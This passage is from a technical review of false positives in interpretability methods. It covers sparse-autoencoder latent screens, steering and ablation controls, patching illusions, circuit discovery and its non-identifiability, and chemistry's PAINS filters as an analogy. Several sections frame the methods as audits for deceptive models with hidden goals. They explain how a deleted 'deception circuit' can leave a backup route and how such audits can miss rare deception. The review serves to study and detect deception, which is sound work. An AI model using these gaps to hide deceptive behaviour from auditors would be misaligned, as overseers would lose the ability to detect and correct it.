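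An auditor can estimate how much the two tests' false hits overlap by running both tests on a null model. If only 5% of randomly chosen latents in that model pass the second test, but half of those that passed the first test do, the tests' errors are far from independent. This check would miss artifacts that arise only in the real model.

### Why activations and interventions disagree

Many safety screens rank latents by activation and then steer with the highest-ranked ones. These two steps measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when both results are correct. They look independent because the first only observes the model, while the second changes it.

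Guo and colleagues define the second quantity exactly. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt and F(H) an output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how sensitive the output is to each entry of H. For a small edit, the average effect is approximately

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

α is the change in each entry times the output's sensitivity to that entry, summed over entries and averaged over prompts. Guo and colleagues call it the *intervention attribution*.

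In a small example, two neurons always have the same value and the output copies the second one. The first neuron predicts the output perfectly, so a probe that reads it will imply that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1. But raising it doesn't change the output, which depends only on the second neuron.

If the output copied the first neuron instead, every ordinary text would produce the same activations and the same output as before, but raising the first neuron would now have its full effect. No statistic based on those activations and outputs can distinguish the two models, however many texts the researcher collects. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary texts, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

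In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied, partly because the samples were small. The team compared prompts in groups of at most 11. The activations have thousands of entries, but within a group that size they can vary in at most ten directions. More prompts would cover more directions, though perhaps not the ones an intervention uses.

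Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid the problem by calculating the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. In the earlier "Turkish" example, the gradient closely predicted both the negligible effect of removing the top-ranked latent and the larger effect of removing the 23rd-ranked one. The size of the edit would have been a poor predictor, because removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked one.

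Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Linear probes did so in only 17–35%, below the roughly 50% expected by chance, but much of this shortfall comes from the scoring. Each probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for a latent that was inactive there, and the team counted "no change" as wrong. Where the probe and the gradient both predicted a noticeable effect, they agreed on its direction in 54–85% of cases, depending on the model.

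The gradient is also less reliable for strong steering. When Guo and colleagues added each latent's direction at a strength equal to its highest natural activation, the gradient still had the right sign at least 93% of the time. At five times that strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 65–74% of the latents chosen by their activation-based method. The gradient is therefore a low-compute way to choose which latents to steer with, but an auditor who steers strongly has to measure the effect.

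All these interventions moved the activations along the dictionary's directions, so they share any error in those directions. For the "test results" latent that had absorbed part of the deception direction, the gradient would predict that steering causes lies and steering would confirm it, but the label would still be wrong. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between probes and gradients with a second dictionary on three of the models. The gap is therefore probably not specific to one dictionary, but this result doesn't test whether either dictionary's directions match the model's features.

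### Controls for steering and ablation

Steering with a meaningless direction can still change a model's behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of latents behind a model's personas, steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Depending on the layer, 15% to 31% of them had a distinct and consistent effect, compared with 74–79% of the selected latents. Some random directions evoked concepts such as "Burdens" or "Simplification". The gap is hard to interpret because the selected latents had already passed a filter and the random directions had not. If those rates held elsewhere, an auditor who steered with 1,000 meaningless directions would find 150 to 310 with a distinct and consistent effect.

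The noise floor is much lower for a specific effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for answers containing strings of placeholder codes, an odd result of strongly suppressing certain latents. Five random directions at a matched strength produced none in 240 answers, which allowed a true rate of up to 1.6%. With 50 directions, the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 answers, and the upper limit fell to 0.54%. At least some of the six were ordinary bracketed English that the detector misread. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane to control whether a model refuses requests. Planes made of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. An auditor therefore needs to measure the floor separately for each model and behaviour, using more than a handful of random directions.

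A random direction is a fair control only if it moves the activations as far as the latent does. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) also matches strength when it compares a latent with a second kind of control, a direction calculated from the activations without a dictionary. Otherwise, a latent that seems more precise may simply be the weaker intervention.

Random directions may also be too weak a control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little, so the model may barely respond to it. Other latents from the same dictionary, such as the randomly drawn ones Vetter and colleagues used for steering, are a stricter control.

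Some edits do damage of their own. A dictionary rebuilds an activation h as b + Dz, leaving an error e = h − (b + Dz). To ablate a latent, a researcher changes the code from z to z′. Replacing the activation with b + Dz′ changes the latent but also deletes e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The reconstruction error is often large. The fully trained dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had an explained variance of 0.85, which means the error's typical length was √0.15, or 39%, of the activation's typical distance from the average. The error can also contain the behaviour under study. For example, the part that Minder and colleagues' crosscoder missed contained much of the effect of chat training. If an auditor deleted such an error while ablating a "deception" latent, the lying might stop for a reason unrelated to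 the latent. A simple control is a *null edit*, which runs the same procedure but leaves the latent activations unchanged. If the lying still stops, the latent was not responsible.

Even an edit that keeps the error can push the model into a state that no text would produce. The gradient's predictions break down at five times the highest natural activation, which means the model responds differently there than it does to small edits, so results from such large edits should be treated with caution. Chemists handle this problem by measuring the effect at a range of doses. For a latent, an effect that appears within its natural range of activations is better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than one that appears only far above that range. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest setting the latent to values that occur naturally on other texts, and checking whether the edit changes behaviour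 it should leave alone.

### The subspace-patching illusion

*Patching* copies part of the activations from one run of a model into another run, to see whether the output follows. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that patching along a single direction can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. For an input x:

- Neuron A equals x, but the output ignores it.
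- Neuron B is always 0, although the output would respond to it with a weight of 2.
- Neuron C equals x, and the output reads it with a weight of 1.

The output is 2B + C, which equals the input x, and only C carries the information to the output. When x is 1, the neurons (A, B, C) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x is 0, they are (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0.

Now suppose a researcher takes the direction halfway between A and B, and copies the part of the activations along it from the first run into the second. The second run's neurons become (½, ½, 0), and its output becomes 2 × ½ = 1, the same as the first run's. C hasn't changed, though. The patch took a signal from A, which doesn't affect the output, and put half of it into B, which is normally inactive. Because the outputs match, the researcher might mistakenly conclude that this direction carries x to the output.

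This is the problem of unseen directions again. B never varies on ordinary inputs, so no amount of ordinary data can show how changing B would affect the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find reasonable. They also argued that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The three-neuron network still proves that the effect is possible, so the dispute is about what should count as an illusion and how often the effect occurs in practice.

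Two checks expose the false hit in the small network. The first is to patch the parts of the direction separately. Patching A alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching B alone does nothing because B is 0 in both runs. Only patching the mixture has an effect, which is suspicious. The second is to compare the patched activations with natural ones. B is ½ after the patch but always 0 otherwise.

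Latents from a dictionary are probably less prone to this than directions that researchers train to produce a behaviour. A latent pointing partly along B would add activity to a neuron that is always silent, which would increase the reconstruction error that training penalises. The risk rises again if an auditor tries thousands of latents and keeps whichever steers most strongly. Even then, the illusion undermines only the claim about how the model normally works, not the finding that steering with the direction changes the output.

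### Which second test to choose

Suppose the first screen ranked the latents of one sparse autoencoder by their activation on deceptive and honest texts. The possible second tests below are ordered by how much they share with that screen, starting with the one that shares the most. This order is an inference, and it assumes that each test uses newly written texts.

| Second test | What it shares with the first screen | What it can expose |
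|---|---|---|
| Same type of dictionary, another random seed | Training objective, training text and the model's activations | Accidents of one training run |
| Another type of dictionary | Usually the assumption of sparsity, and often the training text | Artifacts of one objective, such as shrinkage |
| Supervised probe on the raw activations | The definition of "deceptive" behind the labels | Artifacts of dictionaries in general |
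| Behavioural test | The definition of "deceptive" | Errors in reading the model's internals |

Retraining the dictionary with another seed is the weakest check, because absorption and hedging can recur in every run. A different type of dictionary is a better check only if the difference affects the suspected artifact. Switching from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK removed most of the false chat-only latents that the penalty had created, but either type of dictionary can absorb one concept into another. A screen of the model's own neurons would share fewer sources of error with the original screen, since it involves no dictionary training.

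A probe on the raw activations uses no dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a fair comparison gives the probe and the latents the same information. They also report a benchmark on steering a model into a chosen language, where a direction calculated from raw activations scored 84.5 and one calculated from latents scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap, but a test without a dictionary evidently need not be weaker.

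New texts matter most for the probe. If the deceptive texts in the first screen were longer than the honest ones, a probe trained on the same texts could learn length as easily as a latent could track it. The two tests would then agree because both detected length rather than deception, much as PTC124 passed in cells and in the cell-free mixture because both assays used firefly luciferase. The new texts should also come from a different source, because a second batch written from the same template would probably have the same flaw.

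A behavioural test identifies deception without using the model's internals. For example, an auditor could collect new conversations in which the latent is very active and others in which it is not, and ask people who haven't seen the activations which ones contain deception. If the latent is a true hit, these judges should find far more deception in the first group. Their errors depend little on the dictionary, though they and the latent could both respond to the same cue, such as an evasive tone.

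However, behavioural tests can miss a hidden goal that a model acts on only in rare circumstances, because the new conversations may not include them. Finding no deception would then be weak evidence about the latent. The remedy is a positive control, like G418 in McElroy and colleagues' work. An auditor could run the test on a model trained to deceive in known circumstances, and discount a negative result from any test that misses that deception.

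## False hits in circuit discovery

A circuit can be a false hit even when every component in it is real, because the connections may be wrong or the model may have another way to do the same thing.

### How automated circuit discovery works

Researchers describe the model as a graph. The nodes are usually MLPs and *attention heads*, the parts that move information between tokens, and an edge means that one component reads another's output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that deletes edges until only a circuit is left. One of their test cases was Greater-Than, a task in which the small model GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The algorithm works as follows:

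1. Collect prompts that show the behaviour and corrupted versions that don't. Here, the first year in the corrupted prompts ends in 01, which rules out almost no completions.
2. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with the one it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
4. If this moves the output further from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good.
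5. Go on until every edge has had its turn.

A *faithfulness* score then measures how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's output. One version is the *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. But its results depend on how it replaces activations. On two tiny models with known circuits, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

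Testing edges one by one is slow, so many researchers use *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP estimates each edge's importance from gradients, much as Guo and colleagues did for latents, and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

### The number of possible circuits

A graph with 32,000 edges has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subgraphs, or about 10⁹⁶³³. Even if the circuit must have exactly 68 edges, there are about 10²¹⁰ candidates, compared with 10⁶ in a dictionary of a million latents. Many of these 68-edge subgraphs don't connect the input to the output, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ reproduced the behaviour, about 10¹¹⁰ would do so.

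ACDC makes one decision per edge rather than examining all these candidates, and it returns a single circuit without showing how many others would have scored just as well. Corrections for multiple testing don't solve this problem, because the other circuits could reproduce the behaviour on new prompts too.

### Two circuits that pass the same test

A network with four components shows how this can happen. The inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and the output should be on when exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR. The components are:

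- h₁ = x + y
- h₂ = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0
- h₃ = 1 if only x is 1, otherwise 0
- h₄ = 1 if only y is 1, otherwise 0

The output is on when h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5.

| x, y | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Full sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

The circuits {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} each give the right answer on every input, but they share no components and suggest different algorithms: "at least one, but not both" and "x alone or y alone". This is another case of non-identifiability, because both circuits have zero error and two components, so faithfulness and size don't distinguish them.

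An algorithm that deletes components one at a time returns {h₃, h₄} if it tries them in the order h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, and {h₁, h₂} if it tries them in reverse. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

The network is also *overdetermined*, meaning that several routes to the output are each sufficient, and this can make ablation misleading. Removing h₁, h₃ or h₄ alone changes none of the answers. Removing h₂ causes a mistake when both inputs are 1, because nothing cancels h₁. A screen that ablated one component at a time would therefore report only h₂, which can never turn the output on by itself. Removing h₁ and h₃ together would show that they matter, but checking every pair in a graph with 32,000 edges would require about 512 million tests.

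Language models have redundant components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for an ablated one, so the behaviour doesn't change. It recommends more targeted interventions to deal with this overdetermination. When the data can't distinguish between explanations, it recommends restricting which ones are admissible.

Each of the two circuits in the XOR network can produce the behaviour, but calling either one *the* mechanism is a false hit. If a developer finds one circuit for a hidden behaviour and deletes it, the behaviour may continue through another.

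### Every circuit in a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran each possible circuit in isolation and found 85 that made no errors.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. A neuron's activations can often be divided into "low" and "high" at more than one point, and each division may correspond to a different gate. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each.

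The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

The number of interpretations makes the disagreement look larger than it is. For one circuit in another network, the team lists 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in the gate assigned to the last neuron. Since both produce XOR, the two gates must give the same output for every combination of inputs that the neuron receives. The count of 85 circuits doesn't have this problem.

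The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model performs a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer rival interpretations than its size suggests, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to check.

The team also found multiple explanations in random, untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. They report this in one sentence, without counts. This case differs from the dead salmon because the networks did compute the gate, so there was something to explain. The result suggests that the surplus of explanations doesn't depend on training.

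### How circuits vary with data and settings

In language models, researchers can instead repeat the search and see whether the circuit changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this with three models and three standard tasks in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

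The team drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and used a variant of EAP to search for a circuit on each. The average overlap index was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 shared edges. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8, or about 89 shared edges out of 100.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied across prompts by about half its average, while the variation in EAP's estimates often exceeded the average.

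The choice of settings mattered even more. On Greater-Than, two configurations for a one-billion-parameter Llama model returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19. The same model's results on the other two tasks are less informative, because the circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more, and it isn't surprising that circuits that don't work are inconsistent.

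Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it may be noise that more data or a better estimator would remove. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this. When the data was resampled, its method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits than the usual variant of EAP, with similar faithfulness.

But a stable result isn't necessarily unique. An algorithm that always tried h₁ first would return {h₃, h₄} from the XOR network every time. The same caution applies to *Certified Circuits* (2026), which reports that, on an image classifier, runs differing only in random seed had an average overlap of 0.97.

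*CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analyst's settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across the resulting circuits. This is more informative than a single circuit, but it can hide redundancy. For example, no component of the XOR network survives every order of deletion, so its core would be empty.

### Testing circuits against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied them to four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models:

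- Greater-Than.
- *Indirect object identification* (IOI), which completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- *Induction*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- *Docstring*, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a piece of code.

They also tested two circuits that had been built into artificial models, as positive controls. Both passed the first three tests.

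| Test | Null hypothesis | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a prompt | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than an irrelevant edge usually would | Induction, possibly Docstring |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | All four |
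| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four or three, depending on the random circuits |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A small dataset makes passing easier, and the induction dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. In the last two tests, a circuit passes only if the data reject the null hypothesis.

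A circuit equivalent to the full model would do better than it on about half the prompts. The IOI circuit did better on 24%, and the other three on 10% or fewer, so all four clearly failed the equivalence test.

To test minimality, the team added a random path to the circuit as a source of irrelevant edges, removed one of the path's edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times. An edge of the real circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than removing these random edges. Removing about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or 20% of those in the IOI circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness. The paper contradicts itself on the Docstring circuit, which passes the test in the main text but has mostly insignificant edges in the appendix.

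The sufficiency test compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between input and output. The Greater-Than and IOI circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

The necessity results are harder to interpret because, for Greater-Than and IOI, replacing every edge in the model with its corrupted value did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. Setting the edges to zero instead removed this effect. The team concludes that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

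These tests make it very unlikely that the four circuits are arbitrary collections of edges. But a random circuit is a weak baseline because, unlike the candidate, it was not chosen by a search for faithful circuits. A stricter null model would be a random network searched by the same algorithm with the same settings.

### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how a circuit can beat every random circuit it is compared with and still support a false conclusion. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, with prompts made of either rare or common words, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits. Each circuit beat 100 random subgraphs of the same size.

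Circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped more than circuits for words of different frequency. The gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.01 to 0.03, but it was statistically significant in all five models. A researcher could easily have concluded from this gap, and reported, that the models have a special mechanism for rare words.

The team tested this by running each circuit on the other groups of words. Edges that appeared in only one group's circuits improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, the team trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

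Lenient scoring had helped to hide this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

If an auditor extracts one circuit from deceptive prompts and another from honest ones, the two will almost certainly differ, so the difference isn't evidence of a deception circuit. The auditor would need to extract several circuits from each set of prompts and test each one on the other set.

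Different circuits don't always perform the same computation, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices, such as the search objective and ablation method, not just the prompts. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42), but their functions were essentially uncorrelated. That result comes from one model and one task. Changing the prompts may mostly reshuffle redundant edges, while changing the method can lead to a different mechanism.

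### Attribution graphs

The circuits discussed so far connect whole attention heads and MLPs, which are hard to label. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced *attribution graphs*, which connect latents instead and describe the model's computation on a single prompt.

The method replaces each MLP with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active latents. The predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add an error term equal to the difference between the predicted and actual outputs on a given prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the substitute then behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt.

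Next, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they have on the prompt. This makes the substitute linear near that prompt, so they can calculate the direct effect of one latent on another. In the method that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the effect of latent s on latent t depends on the direction that s writes (dₛ), the direction that t reads (eₜ) and the way the frozen network carries a signal between them (J). With aₛ for the strength of s, it is

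effect of s on t = aₛ × dₛᵀ J eₜ

Finally, they remove the weak nodes and edges, and people group the remaining latents into a mechanism.

Each of these steps can produce a false mechanism. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

- *Error nodes.* Suppose a latent receives a total input of 10, of which 3 comes from labelled latents and 7 from error terms. The labelled latents make a neat story that covers less than a third of the input. An error node has no label and no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain the rest.
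- *Pruning.* Suppose one latent contributes 2 to the output and 100 others contribute 0.1 each. A cut-off at 0.5 leaves only the first, although the others supply five sixths of the total.
- *Frozen attention.* If the model's decision depends on which earlier word it attends to, the graph takes that choice as given and leaves out the reason for it.
- *A different route.* Suppose the model completes "The currency used in Lyon is the" by first identifying France and then recalling the euro. The latents of a *cross-layer* transcoder can write to several later layers at once, so a single latent for Lyon could supply both outputs. The graph would go from Lyon to the euro in one step, with the right answer and small errors, but no France.

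Intervening in the original model can expose the last of these. If someone replaces the representation of France with that of Japan and the answer changes to "yen", the one-step graph is wrong. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, lets users run such tests by setting latents to any value and watching the output.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator and makes the check systematic. Because a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model, the paper ablates one source at a time in the original and compares the effect on a target with the graph's prediction. The 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical. Single ablations can also miss redundant routes, as they did in the XOR network.

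### What a high faithfulness score leaves untested

A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and still not be the mechanism its discoverers describe. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put this as "Validation is not identification". To conclude from patching that a circuit causes a behaviour, they argue, researchers have to make at least three assumptions:

- *Completeness.* The circuit includes every causal route to the behaviour. In the XOR network, this is false of both two-component circuits.
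- *Pathway exclusivity.* Patching doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant, as it did in the subspace-patching illusion.
- *Metric sufficiency.* The score measures the property in the claim. For example, if an auditor measures lying by the probability of the word "no", the result may be a circuit for saying no.

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to state its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part.

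The ten papers were chosen deliberately, and only one person classified them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no sections on assumptions, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would hardly contain such a section, so this audit adds little. The argument doesn't depend on these counts, though, because the XOR network is enough to show that a perfect score can leave the mechanism undetermined.

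### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the objection that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit of latents and combines their directions to steer the model away from toxic or sycophantic answers. The circuits found from two different samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the steering directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and their effects on behaviour were almost the same. The method averages over many latents, so the steering direction depends little on which edges the search selects. Two samples are few, but someone who only wants to reduce toxic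 answers has little reason to identify the true circuit.

The objection is much weaker when the claim is that a behaviour is gone. If a developer deletes a "deception circuit" and announces that the model can no longer deceive, a second sufficient circuit makes that false. The developer could check by repeating the search after the deletion, using prompts that used to produce the behaviour. In the XOR network, this would find {h₃, h₄} once {h₁, h₂} was gone. In a language model, finding nothing would be reassuring only if the same search could find a deliberately planted backup circuit.

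## Filters that flag known sources of false hits

An *interference filter* is a rule that flags candidates resembling known sources of false hits. Counter-screens and orthogonal tests require an experiment on every hit, but a computer can apply a filter to a whole library before anyone tests anything. The best-known filters in chemistry are the PAINS filters, named after "pan-assay interference compounds". Chemists still disagree about how much a match proves.

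### How chemists built the PAINS filters

In *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)*, Baell and Holloway (2010) wanted to expand their institute's library of 93,212 compounds without buying more of the kinds that had wasted their time. They counted how many of six earlier screens each compound had hit.

All six screens used a technology called AlphaScreen to find compounds that keep two proteins apart. One protein sits on "donor" beads and its partner on "acceptor" beads. Under light, the donor beads release singlet oxygen, a short-lived, reactive form of oxygen that makes nearby acceptor beads glow. A compound that separates the proteins also separates the beads, so the glow fades. But the glow also fades if a compound absorbs the light or uses up the singlet oxygen.

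| Screens hit, out of six | Compounds | Compounds the final filters flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73,162 | 3,186 |
| 1 | 12,079 | 1,372 |
| 2 or 3 | 5,909 | 1,656 |
| 4 or 5 | 1,700 | 1,509 |
| 6 | 362 | 362 |

If the results of the six screens were independent, we would expect far fewer than one compound to hit all six, given the screens' hit rates, so chance can't explain the bottom row.

Baell and Holloway called a compound problematic if it hit at least four screens and gave either more than 85% inhibition in one of them or more than 80% in two. They chose this rule after looking at a compound that they had developed into a potent inhibitor of another target, even though it had hit four of the six screens, with a top inhibition of 81%. That compound narrowly fails to meet the rule's criteria. They acknowledge that they did not know of a less arbitrary cut-off.

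They then looked for chemical fragments that the problematic compounds shared. For each fragment, they divided the number of compounds that hit two or more screens by the number that hit none. This ratio was 11% for the whole library, 8% for compounds with a harmless amide group, and 41% for rhodanines, a suspect group. They aimed for a ratio of at least 30% and revised the fragments until every problematic compound matched one. This produced 480 fragments, or *alerts*. Of these, 16 account for 4,703 of the 8,085 flagged compounds, while the rarest 409 account for 1,186, or about three compounds each.

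The alerts flag 91% of the compounds that hit four or more screens, but this isn't an independent test, because the alerts were derived from those same compounds. Only 23% of the flagged compounds had hit four or more screens, and 39% had hit none.

### Do the alerts work in other assays?

The term "pan-assay" implies interference with assays in general, but six assays that share one readout can't establish that. This is the main point of Kenny's (2018) critique, *A PAINful itch*. In Kenny's view, the alerts predict which compounds will often hit AlphaScreen assays, and chemists have applied them well beyond that.

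One of Baell and Holloway's arguments for using the filters more widely came from dyes that absorb light at the wavelengths AlphaScreen uses. These dyes interfered with every AlphaScreen assay at the same potency, whereas most of the flagged classes hit only some of the six screens. Baell and Holloway therefore suspected that many flagged compounds react with proteins, which would interfere with almost any assay. Kenny quotes a later defence of the filters that repeats this argument.

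Kenny replies that AlphaScreen interference should also produce patchy results, since the measurements are noisy and some compounds remove singlet oxygen better than others. Baell and Holloway's own data support this. Two chemicals that remove singlet oxygen had half their maximum effect at 53 and 85 micromolar, and the screens ran at 25 to 50 micromolar. A slightly stronger compound would fall close to the 50% threshold for a hit, so it would count as a hit in some screens but not in others.

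Baell and Holloway also drew on a screen that used a readout other than AlphaScreen. Fifty compounds from the old library passed both this screen and a follow-up with a third readout, and the alerts flagged 40 of them. Baell and Holloway concluded that these 40 were probably interfering in some way unrelated to AlphaScreen. But a compound that passes tests with two other readouts might also be a true hit, and they report no experiment that would show whether the 40 were true hits or false ones.

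Baell and Holloway also searched published screens, most of which had not used AlphaScreen, for about 15 of their worst classes. These classes turned up as hits against many kinds of target, so they concluded that the problem wasn't confined to their own technology. A qualitative look at 30 other screens from their laboratory, which used different technologies and targets, supported this conclusion. For rhodanines, Kenny calls this kind of evidence indirect at best, because a class can have hits against many targets without any single compound hitting many.

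*A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* reports larger datasets from two libraries screened with fluorescence instead of AlphaScreen. In the first library, the alerts flagged 4% of all compounds and 26% of the active ones. In the second, they flagged 7% and 23%. Flagged compounds were therefore about eight times as likely as the others to be active in the first library and about four times as likely in the second, but 95% and 98% of them were inactive.

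*How frequently are pan-assay interference compounds active* (2017) examined more than 23,000 compounds flagged by alerts for pan-assay interference compounds (PAINS), each tested in hundreds of assays. The median was only two to five hits, and the same alert often appeared both in compounds that hit many assays and in compounds that hit none. A study at AstraZeneca, *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High‐Throughput Screening Assay Technologies*, compared the alerts with direct measurements of interference. The alerts caught 9% of the compounds that interfered with AlphaScreen and 1.5% of those that interfered with two fluorescence technologies, FRET and TR-FRET. The company may already have removed the worst PAINS from its collection, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are. But according to the study, Capuzzi and colleagues had made a similar observation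 elsewhere.

Critics also point out that some approved drugs trigger alerts. Baell and Holloway themselves found alerts in 5.0% of 1,808 launched drugs, close to the 5.8% among compounds in preclinical development. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found them in 12 drugs, or 3% of the essential medicines list. All 12 also match a shorter list of 13 alerts that Baell and a colleague published in 2018. A chemist who discards every flagged compound will therefore lose some good medicines. The alerts may still correctly predict interference, though, because a drug that works in patients can also distort an AlphaScreen reading.

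An alert for assay interference can also be useful because it flags a different problem. Chemists have reported that some compounds called fused tetrahydroquinolines are chemically unstable. Kenny (2023), in *Are fused tetrahydroquinolines interfering with your assay?*, calls this extremely useful to know but finds no evidence that the instability makes them interfere with assays in general.

### How journals and chemists use the alerts now

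In 2017, eight American Chemical Society journals adopted a joint policy on suspect compounds, according to *Biology must develop herd immunity against bad-actor molecules*. Authors must check new active compounds for known problem structures and confirm the activity of any flagged compound in at least two different assays, so an alert leads to more testing instead of exclusion. *The ChEMBL database in 2017*, which describes a large public collection of data on active compounds, likewise warns users not to treat its structural alerts as a blanket filter.

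Popular software now includes PAINS alerts. In *How Reliable Is In Silico ADMET Profiling*, two such programs, ADMETlab 3.0 and SwissADME, gave identical PAINS results for a set of new compounds. This agreement is weak evidence that the results are correct if both programs apply the same published list.

### Track records and trained predictors

A chemist can judge a compound by how often it has been a hit in past assays, rather than by its structure. Gilberg, Stumpfe and Bajorath (2017), in *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference*, calculated hit rates for 327,532 compounds, each tested in more than 257 assays. The median hit rate was 0.4%, or about two hits in 426 assays, and 12.7% of the compounds had hit rates above 1.8%.

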